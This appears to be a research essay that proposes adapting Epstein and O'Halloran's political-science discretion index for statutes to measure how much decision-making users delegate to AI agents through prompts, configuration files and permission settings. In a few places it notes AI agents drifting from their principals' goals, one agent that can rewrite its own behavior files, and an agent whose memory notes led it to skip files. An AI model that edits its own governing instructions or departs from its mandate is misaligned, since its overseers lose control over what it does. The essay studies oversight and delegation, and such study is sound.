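# Measuring the discretion people grant AI agents with political-science indices of delegation

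## What discretion is and what people hand to an AI agent

Delegation means giving someone else the authority to make a decision that one could have made oneself. The person or body that delegates is called the principal. Political scientists have long studied one kind of principal, the legislature, which passes statutes and leaves government agencies to carry them out. Some score each statute by how much it leaves the agency to decide. Users of AI agents are now in a position similar to a legislature's. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. Its user writes some instructions, sets some permissions and leaves the remaining decisions to the agent. With some adaptation, the scores for statutes might show how much people leave AI agents to decide, and whether that amount is growing.

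The scores are meant to measure discretion, which is the room to choose that remains after one counts the limits on the delegated authority. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, imagine that Congress had written a limit of one part per million for airborne benzene, a toxic chemical, into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The Secretary of Labor would have had little choice but to apply it, and the courts would have overturned any other figure. If Congress had asked for a "safe" limit instead, someone at the department would have had to decide what counts as safe, for which workers, over how many years of exposure and at what cost to industry. Both versions give the department a job, but only the second gives it much discretion.

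Discretion makes possible drift, the gap between what the principal wanted and what the delegate does with its discretion. In Epstein and O'Halloran's account, drift arises because the House, the Senate and the President must all agree to reverse a regulation by statute. An agency can therefore move policy away from the original bargain toward its own preference, as long as any reversal would leave at least one of the three worse off. Congress can limit drift by writing bounds into the law, for example by allowing farm price supports only between 60 and 90 percent of a benchmark price.

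Earlier scholars had defined discretion as whatever an agency could do without being overturned. Epstein and O'Halloran defined it by the limits written in the statute, which are often tighter. Their definition makes scoring practical because a coder can read and count those limits, whereas what would be overturned depends on who holds power that year.

### Why principals leave room, and how they limit it

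Legislators delegate because they lack time and expertise, but they limit delegation because the agency may want something different. Epstein and O'Halloran contrast airline safety with tax. Safety rules need technical knowledge, earn politicians little credit when nothing goes wrong, and serve a goal that Congress and the executive share, so Congress delegates. Tax law lets legislators give valuable breaks to organized groups, so Congress writes the details itself despite the work involved. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025), which reviews forty years of modern research on this question, describes a similar tradeoff, in which legislators delegate more when they are uncertain about the right policy and less when an agency would do more harm by departing from their wishes.

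Users of AI agents also often cannot say which situations will come up. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) models a principal in that position, who picks the rule that minimizes her largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from what she could have had if she had known the circumstances. The best rule sets a default action and lets the delegate depart from it only when the case for departing passes a threshold. The delegate may then choose freely within a range. One instruction with roughly this shape is to reorder from the usual supplier unless another is at least 20 percent cheaper, and in that case to pick any firm on the approved list. In the full solution, the principal also randomizes the threshold and the range, which few people would think to do when writing instructions.

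Limits also differ in when they apply. A principal can set them in advance, as with a price ceiling or a duty to consult, check the work as it proceeds, through hearings or budget reviews, or correct the result afterwards, through a court ruling or a new statute. For an AI agent, the equivalents would be a forbidden command, a human who approves each action, and a human who later undoes a change. Reading the text works best for finding limits set in advance. It reveals the others only where the text provides for them, as when a statute grants a right of appeal. Observing the principal's behavior instead is difficult to interpret, because a Congress that never punishes an agency may have lost control of it or may control it so well that threats suffice. Political scientists call this observational equivalence.

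In the classic theory, delegates depart from the principal's goals because they have interests of their own, and this part of the theory needs adjusting for software. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that AI systems can depart from those goals without any such motive, through biased training data, errors in specification or vague objectives. The principal's problem is much the same either way, and a reader of the instructions can see whether the objectives are vague.

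### The parts of a grant

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The request doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform, when it must check with the user, or whether it may pass some of the work to other AI agents. Any answers would be elsewhere in the grant, which is the full set of instructions, permissions and limits that determine what an AI agent may decide and do. The table lists the usual parts of a grant, with invented examples from a programming job.

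| Part of the grant | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing text that the product's maker, or the business deploying the AI agent, places ahead of the user's words | "You maintain the billing service" |
| Task request | What the user asks for this time | "Fix the failing refund test" |
| Configuration file | A text file of instructions that the AI agent reads before each task | "Never change the database layout" |
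| Tool list | The kinds of action open to the AI agent at all | Reading files, editing files, running commands; no email |
| Permission mode | A software setting for which actions the AI agent may take without asking | Edits go ahead; network access needs a yes |
| Spending and time limits | Caps that end the run | Five dollars, or thirty steps |

Some written grants of discretion already resemble short statutes. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) sets out a grant for an AI agent that coordinates hospital discharges. The agent may read the patient's chart, compare medication lists and look up schedules on its own authority. It may draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but it may not sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient or change standing medication orders. It must stop if chart data stay missing for two hours, and it must pass conflicts it cannot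 resolve to a clinician after a set number of attempts. Most users don't write such orderly grants, so a coder has to assemble the equivalent from the scattered parts in the table.

Those parts do not bind equally. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads a configuration file named CLAUDE.md and also accepts permission rules that allow an action, deny it, or require the agent to ask first. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software enforces the permission rules, while prompts and CLAUDE.md only shape what the model tries to do. An instruction in CLAUDE.md such as "Never change the database layout" therefore works only as far as the model complies, whereas a permission rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's view. Statutes have no exact parallel to this difference, and a score that counted each prohibition as one constraint would hide it.

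The remaining settings also need careful reading. Anthropic's *CLI reference*, which lists options for starting Claude Code from a terminal, has two options with similar names but opposite effects. One narrows the agent's discretion by restricting which tools exist, and the other widens it by letting the named tools run without a permission prompt. Caps on spending and steps apply only to runs without a live user, and steps are unlimited unless someone sets a cap.

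Users may grant an agent some discretion without deliberately choosing to. In Claude Code's manual mode, the software asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which Anthropic published in February, described manual approval as the default. By November, Anthropic listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in current versions. A user who never opened the settings but kept the program up to date could therefore have granted more discretion in November than in February.

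*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems, plus five commercial AI agents. It finds that the commercial products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users cannot always control those guardrails.

Permissions alone do not show what the principal meant to delegate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, who cared whether an action matched what they had wanted as well as whether they had allowed it. For example, someone might let an AI agent run any command but ask it only to repair one test. Measuring the agent's discretion by its permissions alone would overstate it, but the request alone would not show that the agent could run any command.

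### Discretion, capability and running time

Capability is what an AI agent can do, and autonomy in use is how long it works without a human. People often use either as a stand-in for discretion, but the three can vary independently. An agent that spends six hours converting ten thousand files by a fixed procedure has high autonomy in use but almost no discretion. An agent that chooses a contractor and signs the contract has a great deal of discretion, even if the the whole task takes thirty seconds. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) partly makes this distinction by separating autonomy as a capability from autonomy as a right, which is the authority to allocate resources and carry out decisions independently.

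Two of these quantities are far apart in Anthropic's February figures. The research group METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, and later models go well beyond that. In actual use of Claude Code, the AI agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, and even the 99.9th percentile was around 42 minutes. Anthropic concluded that the latitude people grant models lags behind what the models can handle. That may well be right, but the comparison is loose because METR's figure measures human working time and the other measures machine running time. A faster model would have shorter runs even if users' instructions stayed the same. Neither figure is based on an examination of what users had authorized.

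*The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates occupational tasks by how far people could hand them to AI agents, and describes the result as an upper bound on delegation. A discretion score would instead have to start from what people actually grant to agents.

Discretion also differs from behavior. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) asked several models to make one recommendation for a group whose members wanted different things. When told which rule to use for combining the preferences, every model picked the correct winner on every trial. When left to choose the rule themselves, Claude and Qwen shifted toward the outcomes of one particular rule, while GPT shifted away from them in one experiment and barely moved in the other. The models had equal discretion and applied the rules equally well, but their results differed. A score that measures the discretion a principal grants should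 rate these cases the same, but it cannot predict the results.

### Why anyone would want the number

The main reason to measure discretion is to track how much decision-making people hand over to AI agents. Earlier work on US statutes suggests that impressions are a poor guide. In the late 1960s, critics of Congress feared that it was giving away more power while keeping less control over it. Epstein and O'Halloran later scored 257 major postwar laws with a discretion index, which weighs the share of a law's provisions that delegate power against the constraints on that power. Average discretion was high in the 1960s and low in the 1980s, and it fell over the whole period. The share of provisions that delegated power stayed roughly level while the constraints increased, so a count of delegations alone would have missed the decline.

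The same ambiguity applies to AI agents. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. This shows that people delegate more often, but not whether they are typically giving agents more discretion or giving them bigger jobs with more rules.

A second reason is that delegation can become hard to take back. Wuttke and colleagues argue that as governments shed the staff who used to do a job, they lose the practical means of reclaiming it from an AI system. Their survey experiment in the United Kingdom suggests that public opinion may give little early warning. Descriptions of efficient AI services raised people's trust in government while lowering their sense of control, and trust fell sharply only when the descriptions emphasized the risks. A record of what people had authorized would show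 how much they had delegated, whether or not anyone felt uneasy. A high score would not be bad in itself, because on the expertise argument, a principal who grants too little discretion wastes a capable delegate.

### Published work so far

Nobody appears to have published a score of this kind for AI agents. Six searches in early December 2026, four of a preprint archive and two of the open web, found no work that codes an AI agent's instructions and permissions the way political scientists code statutes. They could have missed a paper that uses different terms, so a precedent may exist.

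Researchers still score laws for discretion. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026) rates US local ordinances by how much a citizen's exposure to enforcement depends on an official's choice. An ordinance rates high only if it could be enforced against many people and its wording lets officials choose which ones. The paper does not rate AI agents.

The nearest quantitative work on AI measures disagreement between interpreters. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) treated 56 rules adapted from the written principles for Anthropic's Claude models as statutes and had five AI models judge whether responses complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. This is good evidence that vague wording leaves some judgment to the interpreter. But disagreement is a different quantity from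 delegated discretion, since "spend what you think best" is clear and delegates a lot. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) offers metrics for the latitude of the people or programs that judge which model outputs are better or safer. That latitude concerns how developers shape a model, before any user gives it a task.

Other authors apply theories of delegation to AI without scoring how much discretion people grant. Kolt draws on economics and the law on people who act for others, and Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, lists indicators, among them spending limits, activity logs and rollback procedures, but expressly declines to reduce legitimacy to a simple metric. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence*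 (2026) proposes an index of how well users design their delegation. That index would not measure discretion either, because a careful grant and a careless one could leave an agent the same room to choose.

The gap may exist partly for practical reasons. Epstein and O'Halloran worked from summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, which had already broken each law into its major provisions. No one publishes such summaries for AI agents. What people grant an agent is spread over several files and settings, many of them private, and a user can change the permission mode during a task.

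## How Epstein and O'Halloran scored discretion in statutes

Epstein and O'Halloran calculated a law's discretion score from three counts: all its provisions, the provisions that delegate authority to the executive branch, and the kinds of constraint, from a fixed list of fourteen, that appear anywhere in the law. Most of the judgment is in deciding what counts as a delegation or a constraint. The appendices to their book on the same laws, *Delegating Powers* (1999), contain the coding rules and a sample coding sheet.

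### The laws and their provisions

The sample came from a list of 267 important laws enacted from 1947 to 1990, compiled by another political scientist, David Mayhew. He wanted to show that Congress passes about as many important laws under divided government, when the President's party does not control both chambers, as it does when one party controls the presidency and both chambers. He first listed the laws that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* picked out in their year-end roundups, then added laws that historians and other observers later judged to be of lasting importance. These additions stop in the early 1980s because books looking back on the period did not yet cover later laws.

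Epstein and O'Halloran added the important laws of 1991 and 1992 to the list. They dropped treaties, constitutional amendments and any law summarized in too little detail in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that reports on Congress. This left 257 laws. Because they borrowed the list, nobody had chosen the laws with discretion in mind. Borrowing it also limited the study to major legislation. In a January 2015 draft, Bolton and Thrower object that the index covers few laws and overlooks key parts of them.

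The average law had 45 major provisions in its *Congressional Quarterly* summary, with a range of 1 to 674. For each provision, the coder decides whether it gives the executive branch discretionary authority. Epstein and O'Halloran count the Clean Air Act of 1970's requirement that industries use the "best available control technology" as a delegation, because it left the Environmental Protection Agency to decide what "best" meant. They don't count Congress's 1973 decision to raise Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent, because officials had to carry out the increase but had no discretion over it. Such a provision still counts toward the law's total number of provisions. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 had 136 major provisions, only three of which delegated substantive authority.

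The count is based on a view of lawmaking as a pyramid of decisions, with basic choices at the top, such as who receives Social Security and on what basis, and details at the bottom, such as when to mail the checks. Congress has to make the top choices itself, because the courts require it to give agencies at least an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it almost never decides the details at the bottom. Laws differ in how far down the pyramid Congress goes, and the share of provisions that delegate roughly measures that depth. The measure is rough partly because every provision has the same weight. A power like the one Congress gave the President in 1934, to cut tariffs by up to half, would count as one provision, the same as permission to set a filing deadline.

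### The fourteen kinds of constraint

Epstein and O'Halloran drew up their list of constraints by reviewing the research on congressional oversight and then reading the laws in the sample. Each category is a yes-or-no question about the law as a whole. The last column of the table gives the share of the 257 laws that contained at least one instance of that constraint.

| Category | The law has it if it... | Share of laws |
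|---|---|---|
| Appointment power limits | restricts executive appointments beyond the Senate's usual power to confirm | 32% |
| Time limits | makes delegated authority expire after a fixed period | 50% |
| Spending limits | caps what the agency may allocate to an activity, by a figure or a formula | 50% |
| Legislative action required | makes the agency's decisions wait for approval by Congress | 12% |
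| Executive action required | makes them wait for approval by another agency or the President | 11% |
| Legislative veto | lets Congress, acting alone, strike down a regulation afterwards | 13% |
| Reporting requirements | demands specific reports on the agency's rulemaking | 55% |
| Consultation requirements | makes the agency consult someone, public or private, before it acts | 29% |
| Public hearings | explicitly requires them | 12% |
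| Appeals procedures | gives people harmed by the agency's actions a way to appeal | 26% |
| Rulemaking requirements | prescribes how the agency makes rules or decides cases, beyond the general statute on agency procedure | 79% |
| Direct oversight | has an outside body review the agency, for example through an audit | 7% |
| Exemptions | excuses a group, product or interest from part of the regulation for a time | 46% |
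| Compensations | gives a group, industry or state extra time or some other concession for its costs | 16% |

The original table has fourteen categories, though some later papers give the number as seven. In *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, Franchino (2023) also describes the constraint ratio as a count of types divided by fourteen.

The law on military base closings that opens *Delegating Powers* is a good example for applying the list. In 1988 Congress wanted to close some bases but trusted neither the Defense Department nor itself to choose them, since members of Congress protect their own districts. It gave the job to a commission of twelve, whom the Secretary of Defense chose in consultation with Congress. No more than half of the commission's staff could have worked for the department before. The Secretary then had fifteen days to accept or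 reject the commission's list of bases as a whole. If he accepted it, the closings went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution of disapproval within forty-five working days.

On the published definitions, a coder would probably mark this law for appointment limits and for required executive action. It is less clear whether the law counts as having a legislative veto, because Congress could block the list only through a resolution that the President could veto. The law also required each closing to pay for itself within six years. This rule kept Fort Monroe in Virginia off the list, because clearing the site of old waste, including unexploded Confederate shells, would have cost more than the closing would save in its first 25 years. Yet the rule fits none of the fourteen categories, because most of them concern procedure, and a limit on the content of a decision enters the constraint score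 only in special cases, such as a spending cap.

Because the answers are yes or no, a law that requires ten reports scores the same as a law that requires one. Franchino finds hardly any consensus among researchers on how best to measure constraints.

### Combining the counts

Call the number of provisions P, the number that delegate D, and the number of constraint categories present k. The delegation ratio is the share of provisions that delegate:

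r = D / P

The constraint ratio is the share of the fourteen categories that appear in the law:

constraint ratio = k / 14

The discretion index takes the delegation ratio and subtracts the constraints, after multiplying them by the delegation ratio:

discretion index = r − r × (k / 14)

This is the same as r × (1 − k/14). Suppose a law has 40 provisions, of which 20 delegate, and 7 of the 14 categories appear somewhere in it. The delegation ratio is 20/40, or 0.5, and the constraint ratio is 7/14, also 0.5. Subtracting their product, 0.25, from the delegation ratio leaves an index of 0.25.

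The multiplication matters because the two ratios are shares of different things, one of provisions and the other of categories. Subtracting 0.5 from 0.5 directly would give this law a score of zero, the same as a law that delegated nothing, even though half of its provisions delegate authority. If only 4 of the 40 provisions delegated, direct subtraction would give 0.1 − 0.5, or −0.4, and negative discretion is hard to interpret. Multiplying the ratios before subtracting gives that law a score of 0.05. Epstein and O'Halloran explain that this scaling avoids negative values, puts delegation and constraint into common units, and keeps the index between zero and one.

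The formula therefore discounts whatever authority the law delegates by one fourteenth, about 7 percent, for each kind of constraint. A law that delegates nothing scores zero however many procedures it contains, which seems right, since those procedures have no delegated authority to limit. One drawback is that the discount applies to the whole law, so a hearing requirement attached to one provision reduces the score for all the others too. Very different laws can also get the same score. The law in the example gets 0.25, and so does a law that delegates in a quarter of its provisions with no constraints, so anyone using the index should keep the two ratios alongside it.

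The article's notation can mislead a reader who tries to reproduce the numbers. The constraint term in its formula is already multiplied by r, but the average "constraint ratio" it reports, 31 percent, has to be the plain share k/14, because the frequencies in the table above add up to a little over four categories per law, which is 31 percent of fourteen.

### What the scores looked like

On average, 28 percent of a law's provisions delegated authority, 31 percent of the constraint categories were present, and the discretion index was 0.18. Only nine of the 257 laws scored above 0.5 on the index, and only 31 had a delegation ratio of 0.5 or more, so the low scores do not come mainly from Congress delegating heavily and then constraining that authority through procedures.

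The averages also imply that laws that delegated more tended to carry more kinds of constraint. The average index was 18 percent, but it would have been between 19 and 20 percent if constraints had been unrelated to delegation. The difference implies a modest positive correlation of roughly 0.3. Some of this correlation is probably automatic, because there is little reason to include constraints in a law that delegates nothing.

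Twenty-five laws had no delegating provisions. A few are trivial cases, such as the act creating the Martin Luther King holiday, which had one major provision and left nothing to decide. Others needed little from the executive, such as the laws admitting Alaska as a state and banning cigarette advertising on television. The interesting ones are long tax laws. None of the 71 major provisions in the Internal Revenue Code of 1954 delegated, nor did any of the 40 in the Tax Reduction Act of 1975 or the 80 in the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981. Several Social Security and minimum wage increases also had no delegating provisions.

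A law that scores zero here may still give agencies some authority. McCann and Shipan (2021), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, used a database of agencies' regulatory activity together with text searches, and found that more than 99 percent of significant federal laws from 1947 to 2016 contain some delegation. Epstein and O'Halloran's figure is about 90 percent. The studies differ in their samples and in what they measured. McCann and Shipan looked for any delegation to an agency, while Epstein and O'Halloran looked for discretionary authority among the provisions that *Congressional Quarterly* chose to list in its summaries. Such a summary could easily omit a minor grant of authority in a long tax law.

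At the other end, two laws scored the maximum of 1.00, which requires every provision to delegate and no constraint category to appear.

| Law | Year | Discretion index |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Amendments Act | 1969 | 1.00 |
| Inter-American Program appropriation | 1961 | 1.00 |
| Health Research Facilities Amendments | 1965 | 0.93 |
| Mental Retardation Facilities and Community Health Centers Construction Act | 1963 | 0.79 |
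| Maternal and Child Health and Mental Retardation Planning Amendments | 1963 | 0.64 |
| National Defense Education Act | 1958 | 0.64 |
| Clean Air Act Amendments | 1966 | 0.57 |
| McKinney Homeless Assistance Act | 1987 | 0.53 |
| National Aeronautics and Space Act | 1958 | 0.51 |

Defense, foreign policy, health and the environment dominate the laws that grant the most discretion. Epstein and O'Halloran explain the contrast with tax by arguing that, as with airline safety, legislators can expect little credit and plenty of blame in these areas.

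A law with one provision can only have a delegation ratio of zero or one, and a law with three can only have four possible ratios. Longer laws have more possible scores in between. Very short texts will therefore tend to score at the ends of the scale for reasons unrelated to how much the principal trusts the agent, so extreme scores call for some caution.

### The trend from 1947 to 1992

Average discretion fell after the 1960s, and although it varied a good deal from year to year, it was already lower under Nixon, Ford and Carter. Theodore Lowi was among the critics who worried about growing delegation in the late 1960s. His description fits the index for that decade well enough, but the expansion did not continue. By the late 1980s, the leading work in the field was about how carefully Congress limited what it delegated.

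Since delegation stayed roughly level, the decline came from the added constraints. For example, a hypothetical law that delegates in 28 percent of its provisions has an index of 0.22 with three kinds of constraint and 0.16 with six. Epstein and O'Halloran think the constraints multiplied because government was doing more while the number of legislators stayed the same. Members of Congress could not watch everything themselves, so they wrote laws that brought in interest groups, the courts and other parts of the executive to help. That is plausible, though a longer law also has more chances to include each kind of constraint at least once.

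### What went with more or less discretion

Epstein and O'Halloran expected Congress to grant less discretion to a President it disagrees with. They expected it to grant more when the subject is complex, or when the committee that would otherwise write the details has different preferences from the rest of the chamber. They tested these predictions together in a regression, which estimates how the index varies with each condition while holding the others fixed. The regression has 292 observations, more than the number of laws, because some laws went to several committees.

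Under divided government, the index was about 4 points lower, a sizable difference given its average of 18. On a finer measure, the index was also a little under 2 points lower for every ten percentage points by which the opposition's share of seats in Congress exceeded that of the President's party.

This result is less secure than it looks. One party controlled the whole government for most of the 1960s, when discretion was high, and control was divided throughout the 1980s, when it was low, but the published regressions include no term for the year. Among the exceptions that Epstein and O'Halloran point out, the Congresses that granted more discretion than the seat margin would predict all fall between 1957 and 1971, and those that granted less all fall after 1976. The later group includes both Congresses under Carter, when Democrats controlled the whole government. Some of the 4 points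 may therefore reflect a general growth in constraints, regardless of who was in power.

For committees, the measure was ideological distance. Political scientists place members of Congress on a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) according to their votes, and Epstein and O'Halloran compared the middle member of the majority party on each committee with the middle member of that party overall. Laws from more distant committees granted more discretion, by around 2 points for a typical difference between committees. (The article's numbered list of predictions has this one the wrong way round, apparently by a slip. Its argument and its results both point to more discretion.)

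Laws from the House Agriculture Committee, for example, delegated a considerable amount, even though its members represent farm interests far more than the average House member does and might be expected to guard their power over farm subsidies. In Epstein and O'Halloran's interpretation, the other members of the House would rather leave the details to the executive than to a committee that will use them to trade favors.

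Complexity is hard to observe, so Epstein and O'Halloran used three stand-ins: how many hearings the relevant committee held, how many of those were for oversight, and how broad the committee's jurisdiction was. Laws from committees that scored higher on any of these granted more discretion. The reasoning is that agencies can hire experts and run tests, and that they have more incentive than committees to learn about a subject because their rules take effect without a further vote, while a committee's proposal still has to pass a floor vote. Hearings are an imperfect guide to complexity because they have other uses. The article quotes the political scientist Nelson Polsby on some of these, including gathering support for a bill and finding out which groups oppose it. A committee might therefore hold many hearings on a simple but contested subject. The jurisdiction measure helps here because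 it does not depend on hearings and gives a similar result.

When Epstein and O'Halloran put the measures on a common scale, conflict with the President, distance of the committee and complexity of the subject had effects of roughly similar size.

### Does Congress abdicate?

The article was part of a legal argument. Critics such as the law professor David Schoenbrod held that Congress hands hard choices to unelected officials to avoid blame. They wanted courts to stop this by reviving the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule against Congress giving away its lawmaking power. The Supreme Court had used that doctrine to strike down legislation in only two cases, both during the New Deal.

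Epstein and O'Halloran concluded that the critics were wrong about Congress, which keeps most of the decisions in major laws, even on budgets and taxes, where the work is heavy, and attaches constraints when it does delegate. Delegation was also trending downward. They argued that this could fit the critics' account only if policy choices had become easier since the war, which they thought unlikely. They saw delegation as self-regulating, with Congress adjusting the terms as conditions change. They thought a stricter nondelegation doctrine would send decisions back to the committees, which are prone to trading favors and short on expertise. They wanted courts to keep to a minimal version of the doctrine, ensure that agencies follow the procedures Congress has written, and let affected groups challenge agency actions.

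The scores are good evidence against the claim that Congress was delegating more and more power without limits, but weaker evidence about why it delegated. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that a Congress trying to escape difficult choices would not write its own laws on taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage. Legislators can also claim credit for benefits in those areas, though, and Congress delegated most generously in areas that, by Epstein and O'Halloran's own account, offered mostly blame. This pattern fits about equally well with the argument of the critics Peter Aranson, Ernest Gellhorn and Glen Robinson that Congress delegates when doing so shifts more blame than credit to the agency.

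The average of 18 percent is also hard to interpret alone. Nobody has established what score an abdicating Congress would get, and the average depends on the list of constraints as well as on the laws. If the list had included only the common categories, the same laws would have looked more constrained and the average would have been lower. Comparisons between laws or years scored by the same rules do not need a fixed standard, so the decline over time is stronger evidence than the low average.

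## Assembling an AI agent's instructions and coding what they delegate

When an AI agent has no ready-made list of provisions, a coder calculating its delegation ratio must first decide where the grant begins and ends, and then how to divide it.

### The unit and its layers

The unit of analysis could be one task, one session or one configured AI agent. A task is the most natural choice, but many requests are too short for a delegation ratio to mean much. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a user who writes "Plan and book a two-week trip to Bora Bora" and adds only that they want beach time and some cool experiences. A coder who treats this request alone as a single provision would give it a ratio of 1.00, the same as a request to pick somewhere for lunch. A session contains more text, but the user may make several unrelated requests and change the permission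 mode halfway through.

An AI agent's configuration, meaning the instructions and settings that apply until someone changes them, is the nearest equivalent to a statute. It is a suitable unit of analysis for an agent that does one job for many people, such as customer service. For a programming agent, the individual request matters more, so the better unit is probably one task plus all the standing text in force when it starts. A study should use the same unit throughout, because switching units could look like a change in how much people delegate.

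The 2026 paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* suggests a test for what belongs in the unit. It defines a mandate as a record that the principal creates by an act of authorization and can revoke. A system prompt written by a business and a project's configuration file both meet this definition, but a web page that the agent reads does not. The legal definition of a principal that Desai and Riedl quote also helps, since it requires someone to agree that another will act on their behalf and under their control. A shop's customers are therefore not the principals of its refund agent, even though they type most of the messages it receives.

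*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six layers of instruction for a programming agent: the vendor's defaults, the system prompt, tool descriptions, descriptions of skills (reusable procedures), project files and the user's request. Users usually cannot edit the vendor's defaults. A coder measuring how much discretion people choose to grant should therefore leave the defaults out of the count, because a change by the vendor could otherwise make every user appear to grant more. The coder should still record the product's version and date, and can score the defaults separately where their text is public.

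Instruction layers can also contradict each other. In a pilot with nine models, Huang and colleagues found that system prompts, project files and user requests tended to override tool and skill descriptions. The pilot tested only four conflicts, too few to justify a fixed ranking, but a coder short of time could reasonably start with the three stronger layers.

Some of the standing text comes from the agent itself. Claude Code saves notes in private memory files and reuses them in later sessions. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), one run skipped some files that two later runs, without the saved notes, processed. OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent examined in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), can modify the files that define its character and behavior. A coder should therefore copy all the files at a fixed moment and exclude the agent's own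 additions unless the principal has approved them. An agent can also write the first version of a configuration file, as *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) notes. A user who adopts that version has still granted what it contains.

### What configuration files contain

The largest body of evidence on real instructions comes from public programming projects. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) identified eight ways to configure AI coding agents and looked for them in 2,853 projects. Plain-text configuration files were the most common, and often the only one used. However, public projects rarely show users' private settings.

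*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects in October 2026 and found AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, the two main configuration files, in 26.3 percent of them. Of the 2,388 projects with both, only 598 had separate content in each. In most of the others, one file pointed to the other, so a coder who read both as independent texts would count the same provisions twice. Software updates can also change an agent's standing instructions without anyone editing them. Since September 18, 2026, Claude Code has loaded AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md.

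Zarzycki used AI models to divide the files into 341,852 statements and classify them. In the average project, 52.6 percent of statements were rules, 29.8 percent described the project, and 17.6 percent were references such as commands and pointers to other documents. Most projects (77.8 percent) prohibited something, but prohibitions made up an average of only 15.8 percent of binding statements.

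Earlier studies found a similar mixture. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025) classified the rule files for Cursor, an AI code editor, in 401 projects. About 35 percent of the lines gave background on the project, while 8 percent told the model how to behave or respond. Most of the rest concerned coding conventions and good practice. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 files from 1,925 projects and coded a sample of 332 by hand. Three quarters of the sampled files covered testing, 24.1 percent covered the AI agent's role and behavior or its integration with other AI tools, and 14.8 percent covered security.

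When Zarzycki applied the same categories a year later, the estimate for role, behavior and integration was about 71 percent, against 22 percent in the comparable files from the earlier study. The two studies drew on different kinds of projects, so the difference doesn't establish that people now write far more about how agents should behave. The newer estimate is also imprecise, with a margin from 59 to 92 percent.

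None of these studies counted how many decisions the files leave to the agent. Their categories mostly record a statement's topic or how binding it is, and knowing that an instruction is about testing doesn't show whether it delegates anything. The typical delegation ratio of a real configuration file is therefore unknown. Zarzycki's released annotations, which distinguish permissions from mandatory rules, would be a good place to start estimating it.

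Based on the findings, the denominator of the delegation ratio should exclude background description. Nearly a third of a typical configuration file is description, whereas laws consist mostly of provisions that do something. If 10 of 100 statements delegate and 53 are rules, the ratio is 0.10 with everything counted and 0.19 with only the rules. The lower figure would partly measure how much the author explains. Rules and description are not always easy to tell apart, though. Zarzycki classified 60 statements before seeing the models' answers and, excluding references, agreed with the models about 82 percent of the time on whether a statement was a rule or description.

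### Splitting free text into provisions

Researchers have split these files in several ways. Jiang and Nam coded each line, because developers often put one idea on a line. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) divided 481 CLAUDE.md files into lines and sentences, kept connected clauses together, and extracted the segments that contained words such as "must" or "never". This produced 4,661 candidates, of which an AI model classified 870 as security rules. In 50 files checked in full, the word search had found only 66.3 percent of the security rules. It would probably miss a larger share of delegations, since an instruction like "choose whichever seems best" contains none of the usual rule words.

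Zarzycki instead split the text by meaning, putting one claim or instruction in each statement regardless of line breaks, and judged that 55 of 60 sampled statements were divided correctly. This is the best model for coding grants, except that a provision should cover one decision or action together with its conditions. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may install software on a managed computer only if it accepts a duty to notify the chief information security officer. This is one provision with a condition. Counting the duty as a second provision would lower the discretion index twice, first by lowering the delegation ratio and then by adding a constraint.

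Two criteria from research on obedience do not carry over well to measuring delegation. Huang and colleagues cut their rules until a judge could mark each one as passed, failed or not applicable. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, looked for instructions that were explicit, actionable and observable in the resulting code. Requiring provisions to be explicit and actionable is useful, but requiring checkable compliance would tend to exclude the provisions that delegate. For example, an instruction to offer "a fair amount" of store credit has no obvious failing answer.

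### Deciding which provisions delegate

*Measuring Delegation and Discretion in Democratic Political Institutions with Artificial Intelligence* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2024) is an incomplete draft that follows Epstein and O'Halloran's framework. It lists ten kinds of provision that delegate and six that do not, and defines delegation as a major provision that lets another government body move policy away from the status quo. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a provision that lets it settle something the principal could have settled differently.

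The table applies these rules to an invented refund agent for an online shop. The shop is the principal, and the unit is the configured agent. Researchers have used the rules only on legislation, so the AI counterparts are untested.

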